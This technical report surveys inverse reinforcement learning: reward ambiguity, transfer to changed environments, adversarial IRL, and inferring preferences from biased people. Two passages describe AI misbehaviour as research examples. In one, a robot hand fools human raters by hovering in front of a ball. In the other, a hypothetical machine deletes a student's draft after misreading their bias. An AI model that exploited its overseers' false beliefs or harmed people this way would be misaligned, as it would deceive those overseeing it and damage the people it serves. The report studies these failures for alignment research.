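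Another approach is to pick one reward from the set and estimate it. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one whose squared values are smallest on average over the expert's behaviour. In the Home and Work example, with unlimited data, the method gives about −0.68 for staying at Home, −0.63 for going to Work, 0.32 for staying there and −0.74 for leaving. It would give the same estimates if the agent's true reward were the bonus scheme or any other reward in the earlier table.

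Belomestny and colleagues prove how fast their estimate approaches this chosen reward, depending on how smoothly the Q values vary and how many dimensions the state has. With four dimensions and moderately smooth values, the squared error shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the record's length. They also prove that no method can do much better, but in that proof they fix the potential in advance. Both results therefore describe how hard it is to learn the part of the reward that behaviour determines. They describe the chosen reward as a representative of the set, not as the expert's true reward.

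Adversarial methods have the same limit. In adversarial IRL, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's, while the learner tries to make its steps indistinguishable. Kang shows that if training succeeds completely, the score the classifier learns for each step is log π(a | s), the myopic reward, which an observer could have found by counting. Splitting that score into immediate reward and future value requires further assumptions about the reward and the environment.

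The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* estimates the policy, then selects a single reward by adding an explicit assumption, such as a known reward for one reference action in each state. In the Home and Work example, it selects the wage if moving is assumed to have zero reward, and the bonus if staying put is. Both assumptions seem harmless, and the agent's behaviour is equally consistent with either.

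## When does the remaining ambiguity matter, and what removes it?

The ambiguity does not matter to someone who only wants to copy behaviour in the environment where they observed it, because the wage and the bonus scheme lead to the same behaviour there.

Now suppose that moving from Home stops working, so an agent that tries to go to Work stays at Home. An agent at Work on a wage stays there, because staying is worth 10 and leaving is worth 0. Under the bonus scheme, the observer has recorded a reward of 9 for going to Work, so an agent at Home can now collect 9 every day by trying and failing. This is worth 9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 90. Leaving Work is worth −10 + 0.9 × 90 = 71 and staying is worth 0, so the agent accepts the penalty, goes Home and tries the failed move for ever.

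This happens because the observer assigned the reward of 9 to the attempt. If the reward were for arriving at Work, a failed attempt would earn nothing and the agent would stay at Work. But the observer has seen only successful attempts, so it can't tell which version is right.

Using a learned reward in an environment with different dynamics is called transfer, and it is a major reason to learn a reward instead of copying a policy. Cao and colleagues connect it to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of forecasting models. People change their decision rules when a government changes its policy, so a model of their old rules predicts the new ones badly. Learning a reward is supposed to avoid this problem, but it can only do so if the reward is correct in the respects that the change affects.

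### Which predictions are safe

Some changes are harmless whichever reward the observer picked. The table shows what an agent at Work should do after five different changes:

| Change | On the wage | On the bonus scheme |
|---|---|---|
| The option of moving from Home disappears | Stay | Stay |
| The option of leaving Work disappears | Stay | Stay |
| Staying at Work costs an extra 2 a day | Leave | Leave |
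| The reward for leaving Work is half what it was | Stay | Leave and come back, repeatedly |
| Moving from Home is still possible to attempt, but fails | Stay | Leave and keep trying |

If an option disappears, the remaining steps still lead to the same places, so the amounts that potential shaping added to them still cancel. They also cancel if every candidate reward changes by the same known sum. Halving a reward changes the candidates by different amounts, since 0 stays at 0 while −10 becomes −5. Changing where a step leads is unsafe because the amount added to that step still reflects its old destination.

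A road closure is therefore a safe case, as long as drivers know about it and it only removes a choice. The Danish car study that Rawat and Rust describe is also close to safe, because a tax adds a known sum to a price. The economist still has to know how much reward a krone is worth to car owners. Predicting what drivers would do if a familiar road led somewhere new is much riskier.

### A second environment or a second discount factor

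A few days of watching the agent in the changed environment would show whether it is on the wage or the bonus scheme. At Home, staying and trying to leave now have the same result, so the agent's choice between them depends only on their immediate rewards. At a temperature of 1, a soft-optimal agent tries to leave on 50 per cent of days if it is on the wage and on 99.99 per cent if it is on the bonus scheme.

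The observer can then go back to the original record, in which the agent went to Work on 67 per cent of the days it started at Home. If the two actions have equal immediate rewards, the whole preference for going must come from what happens afterwards. This gives the difference in value between Work and Home, and the formula from the previous section then gives all four rewards, up to a constant added to each. (The constant makes no difference to an agent that carries on for ever. In a task that can end, it could make the agent hurry or delay.)

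Observing a second agent with the same reward but a different discount factor can also remove the ambiguity. With a discount factor of 0.5, the second agent goes to Work from Home on about 59 per cent of days if the reward is the wage and 99 per cent if it is the bonus. The second figure is higher because the bonus comes at once and the later penalty counts for less.

Cao and colleagues proved that two soft-optimal agents with the same reward are enough in general, if their environments or discount factors differ in the right way. The equation to check is:

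w(s) − γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ · Σ p̃(s′ | s, a) · w̃(s′) for every s and a

The symbols with a tilde belong to the second agent. The data determine the reward up to a constant if this equation holds only when w or w̃ is the same in every state. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping. The reward stays ambiguous if some change to it counts as shaping in both environments.

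In a test with ten states and five actions, Cao and colleagues fitted rewards to the behaviour of one agent with a discount factor of 0.95, starting from six random points. The fitted rewards reproduced the agent's policy almost perfectly but did not match its true reward. When they added the policy of a second agent with a discount factor of 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

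*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the condition into a test that a computer can run. With n states, the two agents' value functions contain 2n unknown numbers, and each action in each state gives one equation linking them. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when 2n − 1 of these equations are independent. By this test, the reward was identifiable in all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments, and in a grid of 100 squares where the agent failed to move as intended with probability 0.4 in one version and 0.2 in the other. The test extends to any number of agents.

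A pair of environments can pass the test and still be too similar to be useful in practice. If the move from Home failed on only one day in a hundred, an agent on the wage would set out for Work on 66.5 per cent of its days at Home and an agent on the bonus on 67.0 per cent. The observer would need thousands of days to tell the two agents apart. Errors in the estimated dynamics can also make a pair pass when it should fail, so Rolland and colleagues calculate how clearly a pair must pass for a given size of error.

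The larger drawback is the assumption that both experts have the same reward. An observer who finds one patient person and one impatient person has no particular reason to think they like the same things. The observer also has to know both discount factors. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching a single expert whose environment changes over time. This is more plausible, especially in economics, but it still assumes that the expert's reward stays fixed and that the expert adapts to each change.

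### What no number of experts can settle

In some environments, the reward stays ambiguous no matter how many experts we observe. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the state includes something, such as the weather, that changes independently of the agent and the rest of the state. Adding 5 to the reward on every sunny day, for example, doesn't change any expert's behavior in any of the environments, because no expert can affect the weather.

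The extra 5 also makes no difference to predictions, as long as the agent still can't influence the weather. Rolland and colleagues give an exact criterion for when a prediction is safe, based on whether data from an expert in the new environment would rule out any rewards that fit the existing data. If it wouldn't, all of those rewards give the best policy in the new environment. If it would, at least one of them gives a worse policy there. The broken move fails this test, since watching an agent in that environment would distinguish the wage from the bonus.

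Rolland and colleagues tested the criterion in a grid world where the wind pushed the agent one extra square in a random direction. With four experts, each acting under a different mix of winds, the recovered reward was still wrong, but a policy planned with it under a new mix matched the best policy. Adding more experts did not improve the result. They suspect that the number of experts needed depends on the number of wind directions.

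In a second example, a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. Identifying the reward would have taken 799 independent equations, and observing the firm at two low levels of volatility gave only 552. The recovered reward still predicted the firm's behaviour when the volatility parameter was at least 15 times higher. When the researchers also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, remaining capital and investment), the data were enough to identify it exactly. All the experts in these tests were simulated and followed the soft-optimal rule, so the tests confirm the mathematics but give no evidence about real firms.

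### Assumptions in place of a second environment

An observer with only one environment has to assume something about the reward. Economists often assume that they know the reward for one reference action in each state. Magnac and Thesmar proved that this is enough, and Kang sets out the steps. If the reference action b has a reward of 0, the value function must satisfy:

V(s) = γ · Σ p(s′ | s, b) · V(s′) − log π(b | s)

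The observer knows everything in this equation except V, and the equation has only one solution. As before, that solution gives the wage if the reference action is moving and the bonus if it is staying.

Kang calls the assumption "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because any behaviour the model allows can be fitted by some reward that is zero for the reference action. But the choice of reference action can affect predictions. Once the move from Home breaks, the model predicts that the agent will stay at Work under one choice and leave under the other. The choice therefore needs evidence. A known price would be enough, such as the price of the new engine when the reference action is to replace a bus's engine.

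Another common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. Unlike a reference action, this assumption can conflict with the data. An agent in either state of the example chooses between being at Work tomorrow and being at Home tomorrow. If today's reward is the same whatever it does, it should choose Work equally often from both. In fact it chooses Work on 67 per cent of days from Home and 84 per cent from Work, so no state-only reward fits. (The wage rewards staying at Work and not leaving it, so it depends on the action.)

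When a state-only reward does fit, whether it is the only one depends on which states the agent can reach from each state. Two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. Cao and colleagues show that if the outcome of each action is known in advance, the data identify the reward up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. If outcomes are uncertain, identifying the reward also requires the agent to have enough different actions.

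A deadline can also help if the reward stays the same from day to day. On the last day, the agent chooses by immediate reward alone because nothing follows. An agent at Home is then equally likely to go or stay if it is paid the wage, but almost always goes if it is paid the bonus. Kuno Kim and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2021 for actions whose outcomes are certain, and Cao and colleagues extended it to actions whose outcomes are uncertain. In the example, records of many two-day episodes starting at Home would be enough. In general, the agent must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps from the start.

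Both conditions fail if, for example, every state belongs to either a day shift or a night shift and the shifts always alternate. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every day-shift state and subtracting 10 from that of every night-shift state changes nobody's behavior, because 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.

Some rewards change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse because the reward can then take a different value for every state at every time step. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for the explanation with the fewest reward changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, extending each period as far as one fixed reward can explain before starting another period. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes and that the computation stays manageable as the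 problem grows. However, if several rewards fit a period, the algorithm may pick any of them.

Shehab and colleagues also consider rewards built from as few features as possible, without being told what the features are. They treat this as finding a low-rank matrix, for which efficient approximate methods exist. Both approaches favor simple explanations. This is a sensible default, but if somebody's tastes do change every week, the simplest explanation will be wrong.

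### Adversarial imitation and adversarial IRL

These methods need a list of states and a model of the dynamics, which a robot with continuous joint angles doesn't have. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, works from samples instead. It rewards the learner for steps that a classifier, called the discriminator, classifies as the expert's. Once the learner has copied the expert perfectly, the discriminator gives every step a probability of one half of being the expert's, so it is no use as a reward for anything else.

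Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the discriminator a particular form so that a reward would be left at the end:

D = exp(f) ÷ (exp(f) + π(a | s)), where f = g(s) + γ · h(s′) − h(s)

Here D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert, and π is the learner's current policy. The function g is meant to become the reward and h the potential. Training repeats these steps:

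1. The learner acts in the environment and records its steps.
2. The discriminator adjusts g and h to separate those steps from the expert's.
3. The learner improves its policy, using log D − log(1 − D) as its reward. This equals f − log π(a | s).

Suppose the learner takes some action with probability 0.2, and exp(f) for that step is 0.6. Then D is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75, and the learner's reward is log 3, or about 1.1, so it takes the action more often. If f stays the same, the reward reaches zero when the learner takes the action with probability 0.6. When training succeeds, f becomes the myopic reward, which is the logarithm of the expert's action probability.

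That fixes the sum of the three terms in f but not how it divides between them. If g could depend on the action, any h could be paired with a g that gives the same sum, so the ambiguity would remain in full. Fu and colleagues therefore let g depend only on the state. They prove that, under some conditions, g then equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the true value function plus a constant. According to Kang, the conditions are that the true reward depends only on the state, each action has only one possible outcome in a given state, all states are linked and reachable, and training converges exactly.

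Kang also shows that dropping any one of the conditions can bring the ambiguity back. When outcomes are uncertain, for example, f depends on which state the agent lands in, but the expert's action probability does not, so the two may be impossible to match. A 2024 variant of the method replaces h(s′) with its average over the possible next states, which fixes the mismatch. Identifying the reward still requires actions that differ enough in where they tend to lead.

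Fu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. They learned a reward from an expert that ran forwards on a healthy ant, then shrank and disabled two of its front legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. Scores are averages over five runs:

| Method | Score on the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| Policy copied from the healthy ant with GAIL | −58.8 |
| Earlier adversarial method, state-only reward | −43.4 |
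| Adversarial IRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |

The healthy ant ran sideways. With the state-only reward, the disabled ant learned to turn and face forwards, then crawl using its hind legs. With the other learned methods, including adversarial IRL with a reward that could depend on the action, it did not move forwards at all. This is good evidence that the restriction on g matters, because the two versions of adversarial IRL differ in little else. But the disabled ant trained on the state-only reward scored only about 40 per cent of what it did when trained on the true reward.

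The restriction can also make the learner copy the expert less well when the environment stays the same. On a simulated cheetah with the same body in training and testing, adversarial IRL scored 1,840 when the reward could depend on the action and 892 when it could not, compared with 1,811 for the expert. So a designer who uses the restriction to prepare for a change in the environment may have to accept worse copying.

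### When the agent's beliefs are also unknown

The methods that use a second environment assume that the agent knows how each environment works. Suppose an agent on the wage hasn't noticed that the move from Home is broken. It still sets out for Work on 67 per cent of its days at Home, instead of the 50 per cent it would if it knew. An observer who assumes the agent knows about the change would conclude that setting out is worth about 0.7 more than staying, even though it leads nowhere. Combined with the original record, this implies that Home and Work have equal value. The result is the myopic reward from the previous section, which fits both records perfectly because an agent that hasn't noticed the change behaves exactly like one that doesn't care about the future.

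Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how far unknown beliefs limit prediction of an agent's behaviour even when the observer can see its rewards. They assume the agent chooses what it believes is best and is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watches it. It may still be wrong about how those effects come about.

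In their example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. Two of every five patients have blood pressure at a certain level. A works for one of these two, and B works for both. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients on a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. Nobody has seen how the other three patients would respond to either treatment at that level, so the system's choice depends on how it predicts they would respond.

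Bellot and colleagues give two sets of beliefs that are both consistent with all the observations. Under the first, A would work for 20 per cent of patients on the drug and B for 80 per cent. Under the second, A would work for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent. The system would choose B under the first set and A under the second, but its past behaviour is the same under both.

The data limit B's believed advantage to between −40 and +80 percentage points, because its observed advantage is one patient in five and the three unseen patients could change that by up to three in five either way. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out a decision only when some alternative beats it even under the least favourable beliefs. In this example, B's lead among the patients already seen at that blood pressure would have to exceed the share of patients never seen at it. Watching the system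 treat any number of additional patients without the second drug would not narrow the range.

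## Can preferences be separated from mistakes?

The AI system that Bellot and colleagues imagine may be wrong about the world, but it always chooses what it believes is best. People don't always do this. They put off work they want to finish and pay for gym memberships they never use. An observer who assumes that every choice shows what a person wants will misread such people's preferences. To avoid this, the observer has to decide which choices were mistakes.

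### Four explanations of a late night

Suppose that at eleven every night Maya can go to bed or carry on watching videos, and that she always carries on. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide behaviour like this into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of a person's reasoning, including their biases. Maya's evenings fit at least four combinations:

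| Planner | Reward | What would help Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best option | Videos 1, bed 0 | More videos |
| Chooses the worst option | Videos −1, bed 0 | Switching the phone off |
| Plays videos whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing makes a difference |
| Gives tomorrow half the weight of tonight | Videos 2 tonight, sleep 3 tomorrow | Switching the phone off |

In the last row, sleep is worth more than videos, but the person gives it half weight when choosing, so it counts for only 1.5 and they choose the videos.

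Most people who know Maya would pick the last row, perhaps because she complains of being tired and once set an alarm to remind herself to stop. But complaining and setting alarms are also behaviour. A planner that chooses the best option will do both if the reward function gives a point for each, and a planner that ignores the reward will do both if it is programmed to. In general, any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy.

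More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Paul Christiano made the same point in 2015 in "The easy goal inference problem is still hard". He calls the problem "easy" because he grants the observer unlimited data and computing power, but it is still hard because the observer needs an account of human error. The wage and the bonus scheme led to different behaviour once the agent's environment changed, whereas these explanations can predict the same behaviour in every environment. Whatever a machine does for Maya, its loss under some reward that fits her behaviour is at least half the worst possible loss.

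### Why the simplest explanation is the wrong one

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward, and argue that this preference picks the wrong pair:

1. Running a planner on a reward gives the policy, and takes about a line of code. So no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
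2. Starting from the policy, another line or two gives a planner that ignores the reward. It is just as easy to write a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and pair it with a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward. These odd pairs are therefore about as short as any pair can be.
3. The intended pair has to be longer, because it also specifies how strong each bias is in each situation.

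The first two steps can be proved if the programming language can express these operations briefly. The third is a conjecture. To support it, Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account of human planning would have to include the size of that effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what counts as rational also vary between cultures, and people sometimes change their judgements after hearing an argument. A reasonable pair therefore seems to contain information that the policy doesn't.

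This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. The shortest program for Maya's behaviour may well be a compressed description of her brain. If her brain computes something like values and plans, the intended pair could be nearly as short as the odd ones. Simplicity would still not select the intended pair, because the usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity also can't rule out the planner that chooses the worst option, because reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs, however complicated Maya is.

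Other measures of simplicity don't pick out the intended pair either. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because the planner that ignores the reward runs as fast as the policy. Penalising only complicated rewards favours a reward of zero, and penalising only complicated planners favours the one that maximises immediate reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated would exclude both of these pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a combination could satisfy the rule by using one pair in half of all situations and the other in the rest.

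Looking inside the person's head is more promising. In one of their examples, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it was using the cards or Bob's manner. But this works only if we know what the program's variables stand for, and we don't have that knowledge for a brain.

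People often agree about which of each other's actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want and what counts as reasonable. A designer has to supply these because observation alone can't. The argument doesn't show that they need to be elaborate. Even the assumption that Maya isn't trying to do as badly as possible removes one row of the table.

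### Assuming particular biases

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) adds two common failings to the behavioural model: false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. In the simplest version, a hyperbolic discounter divides a reward by one plus the delay, measured here in days. $110 tomorrow is then worth 110 ÷ 2 = $55 today, so the person prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the person prefers the $110 when both payments are moved back by 30 days. The exponential discounting used in the rest of this report never produces this reversal.

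In one example, someone walks towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A naive discounter ends up there because they don't foresee the temptation. A sophisticated one foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. But the longer route also passes a closed noodle shop, so a walker who takes it may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The method gives a probability to every combination of tastes, beliefs and discounting.

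Evans and colleagues then gave their model three trips by the same walker, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café by the long route. A model that allows only for random error infers that the walker prefers doughnuts. Theirs gave a 59 per cent probability that the walker prefers the café, and 54 per cent of 50 human participants agreed, though the margin of 7 points makes that result compatible with an even split. A group of 120 people who had first seen the walker go straight to the café twice gave stronger evidence for temptation, rating it the best explanation. Another 71 people, who had not seen those earlier trips, more often mentioned false beliefs or simple preferences.

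All these tests compare the model with human guesses about an imaginary walker, and nobody can check those guesses against real preferences. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs another standard.

Assuming the wrong bias can also mislead a machine about what a person wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work. A machine that assumes hyperbolic discounting may instead infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

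### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, but a planner that always does its worst also satisfies that assumption. They therefore added a second assumption, either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks.

They simulated twelve demonstrators in mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward. Six of the demonstrators were optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or naive or sophisticated about their own discounting. The other six were the same with random errors added. A neural network learned to plan like each demonstrator from 8,000 demonstrations. In one version of the method, the researchers gave it the rewards for 7,000 of these. In the other, they gave it none, but first trained the network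 to plan optimally. The table shows how much of the available reward an optimal planner collected using the inferred rewards:

| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed noisy | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Naive discounter | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| Naive discounter with errors | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
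| Overconfident with errors | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |

When the researchers left out the initial training towards optimal planning, the last method earned 2.6 per cent. Yet this version predicted behaviour in new mazes better than the version with the training. When the demonstrator was optimal, it predicted 72 per cent of moves, compared with 64 per cent for the trained version. It predicted better even though the reward it had learned was nearly worthless, much as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

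Suppose a student revises on 60 evenings and then sits an exam. A model in which the student loves revising predicts 60 of the 61 days correctly. A model in which the student wants a good grade, but which is slightly wrong about how revision helps, might mispredict two evenings and so get only 59 right. A learner that selects models only by predictive accuracy would choose the first, and might then arrange for the student to keep revising indefinitely.

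Shah and colleagues were fairly pessimistic about their method, because the neural network planned imprecisely. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, while the network with known rewards recovered only 86.9 per cent. But the exact planner averaged 71.9 per cent over all twelve demonstrators, because it failed badly with most of those who made random errors. Learning the biases therefore lowers accuracy when behaviour is nearly optimal, but gains elsewhere make up for the loss. The greater obstacle to using the method on people is that nobody can supply thousands of demonstrations labelled with their true rewards.

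### When one of the unknowns is known

If people choose what they believe is best, an observer who knows the reward can try to infer their beliefs from their choices. Professional tennis is a good example because a server presumably wants to win. Suppose a player wins 65 per cent of points when serving to the left and 60 per cent when serving to the right, but mostly serves right. Few players would like serving right enough to lose points for it, so the player has probably misjudged the odds. The calculation has to allow for later points, however, because the receiver can adapt and the player may be taking that into account. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2025), the economists Axel Anderson, Jeremy Rosen, John Rust and Kin-Ping Wong found that most of the elite servers they studied could have won more often by choosing their serves differently.

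An observer who knows a person's beliefs can also use them to infer the reward. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, discuss an experiment in which people watching a video approved of a robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. A learner that takes the approval literally will reward hovering in front of the ball, but if it knows the raters believed the hand was grasping the ball, it can reward grasping instead.

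Lang and Forré represent a belief as a list of features that the rater thinks are present, and a rating as the sum of those features' values. Suppose raters give 10 to clips they believe show a grasp, and 4 to clips they believe show a grasp and a spilled drink. A spill is then worth −6. If raters always believed that a grasp and a spill occurred together, the learner could infer only their combined value. This ambiguity disappears when the raters' beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can really occur. This is a theorem, but it assumes that the learner already knows the beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models might approximate those beliefs in practice, but they haven't tested this.

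### Biases can be informative

A biased person can be easier to learn from than a rational one, if the learner understands the bias correctly. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational walker makes a detour round a hole to reach a large reward, whether or not there is a small one nearby. A short-sighted walker goes for the small reward if it is worth anything, so only the short-sighted walker's route shows whether the small reward has any value.

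Chan and colleagues altered the Bellman equation to produce eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, loss aversion and random error. They simulated each at various strengths in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, and gave the learner the correct model of the bias. With enough data, every kind except loss aversion had some strength at which the learner did better than with a rational person. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the learner found out almost nothing. It got about enough information to halve the possibilities when the driver planned only three steps ahead.

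The benefit depends on having the right model. When the learner treated biased people as merely noisy, it often did worse than if it had ignored the data and kept its prior. For example, if the short-sighted walker takes a small reward because the large one is too far away to notice, a learner that models only random errors infers that the small reward is nearly as good. In many cases, a learner that modeled the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noise. The study used only simulated people, so it doesn't show which biases to put in the model.

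### Which wrong models are harmless

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out which errors in the model still leave the learned reward usable. This depends on what the observer needs the reward for.

Suppose the observer assumes soft-optimal choice and only wants to know the best policy in the environment where they watched the person. In the assumed model, the best action is always the most frequent one, so under the learned reward, whatever the person does most often is best. This is correct exactly when the person's most frequent choice in every state is the best one. If a cyclist should repair a worn bicycle and does so on six mornings out of ten, the observer correctly learns that repairing it is best, whatever explains the other four. With Maya, the observer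 learns the wrong policy because her usual choice is a mistake.

If the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly, far fewer errors are harmless. With unlimited data, a wrong temperature is still harmless because it multiplies every reward by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. With little data, the temperature matters a great deal because it determines how much the observer infers from a single choice. For example, the observer may think riding the worn bicycle is equally likely to be worth 3 or 5. After seeing one ride, the observer still gives the value 3 a probability of 24 per cent if they assume a temperature of 1, but less than 2 per cent if they assume 0.25. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) reports that overestimating people's rationality badly damages the learned reward, and that fitting the rationality level to real data for each type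 of feedback improved learning even when people had systematic biases.

Errors in the discount factor or the transition dynamics are more dangerous, and very small ones can be enough. Potential shaping explains why. The terms it adds cancel only if the observer has the right discount factor and dynamics, and the potential can be as large as we like. Return to the agent who earns 1 a day for staying at Work, with a discount factor of 0.9, and suppose the observer assumes 0.89. With a potential of 200 at Work, the following reward explains the agent's behaviour perfectly at 0.89:

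| Action | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at Home | 0 | 0 |
| Go to Work | 0 | 178 |
| Stay at Work | 1 | −21 |
| Leave Work | 0 | −200 |

Now a machine uses the inferred reward to advise the agent, with the correct discount factor of 0.9. Staying at Work forever is worth −21 ÷ 0.1 = −210 and leaving for good is worth −200, so the machine advises the agent to leave. The error of 0.01, multiplied by the potential of 200, creates a penalty of 2 for every day that ends at Work, which is more than the wage. An error of one percentage point in the chance of reaching Work would leave a similar remainder of 0.01 × 0.9 × 200 = 1.8.

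Few people would believe that somebody gains 178 by going to work and loses 21 a day by staying. An algorithm that favors small rewards would avoid this answer, so the example shows a reward function that fits the data but that a sensible algorithm usually wouldn't return. But favoring small rewards is another assumption that the observer brings to the data.

### Knowing exactly how someone discounts

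Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that knowing how people discount future rewards is not enough to solve the problem.

Their example is a gym membership. Buying it is worth −1, exercising −16 and the later benefit 30, while going home is worth 0 at any point. At the start, a hyperbolic discounter finds the plan worthwhile because its total value is −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. After buying the membership, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they prefer to go home. A naive person buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys it. A resolute person follows the original plan and exercises. Under exponential discounting, all three would act alike.

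Suppose the observer knows that the person is naive and knows the exact discounting formula. The behaviour still fits two very different rewards:

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | 8 |
| Afterwards | 30 | −18 |
| Value of buying, at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, once a member | −1 | −1 |

Under Reward B, the person likes owning a membership, and exercise is fun at the time but painful later. The values at each choice are the same under both rewards, so even a naive person who chooses softly would behave identically. But someone who gave the future its full weight should exercise under Reward A, where the total for exercising is 14, and not under Reward B, where it is −10. A machine trying to correct the person's short-sightedness therefore can't tell from their behaviour whether they should exercise. It would help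 to ask the person what they plan to do when they buy the membership, since they expect to exercise only under Reward A.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. In almost any task that must end, every reward has a counterpart that leads to the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. The exception is when the two ways of discounting agree on how much one step of delay matters. The theorem applies to naive, sophisticated and resolute people who choose soft-optimally, with data from a single environment. It doesn't show which of the three types describes real people best.

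### A more hopeful bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more encouraging conclusion, although they also begin with a bad case. In a task with continuous actions, such as steering, they construct a person who matches the assumed model except for tiny spikes of extra probability at exactly the steering angles in the data. This is enough to make the inferred reward almost arbitrarily wrong. But a real person would be very unlikely to have spikes precisely at the recorded actions.

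Under two conditions, they prove that the error stays in proportion:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the person's action probabilities are from the model's, averaged over the states the person visits. The first condition is that only one reward fits the data best. The second, strong log-concavity, gives the constant c. Roughly, it requires that if raising a reward parameter makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates this condition.

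They also bound the divergence when the person has the wrong discount factor or misjudges the dynamics. In both cases, halving the error halves the bound. But the bounds can be very loose. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is about 3.6. By comparison, the divergence is only 0.11 when a person picks an action 73 per cent of the time and the model predicts 50 per cent.

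The favourable bound is consistent with the example of the agent advised to leave Work, because that example relies on many rewards fitting equally well, which Hong and colleagues rule out by assumption. Skalse and Abate object that real data usually violate this assumption, and that nobody has established how often log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between rewards, because two close rewards can lead to very different behaviour. The wage and the bonus scheme show the opposite problem, since they are numerically far apart but lead to the same behaviour.

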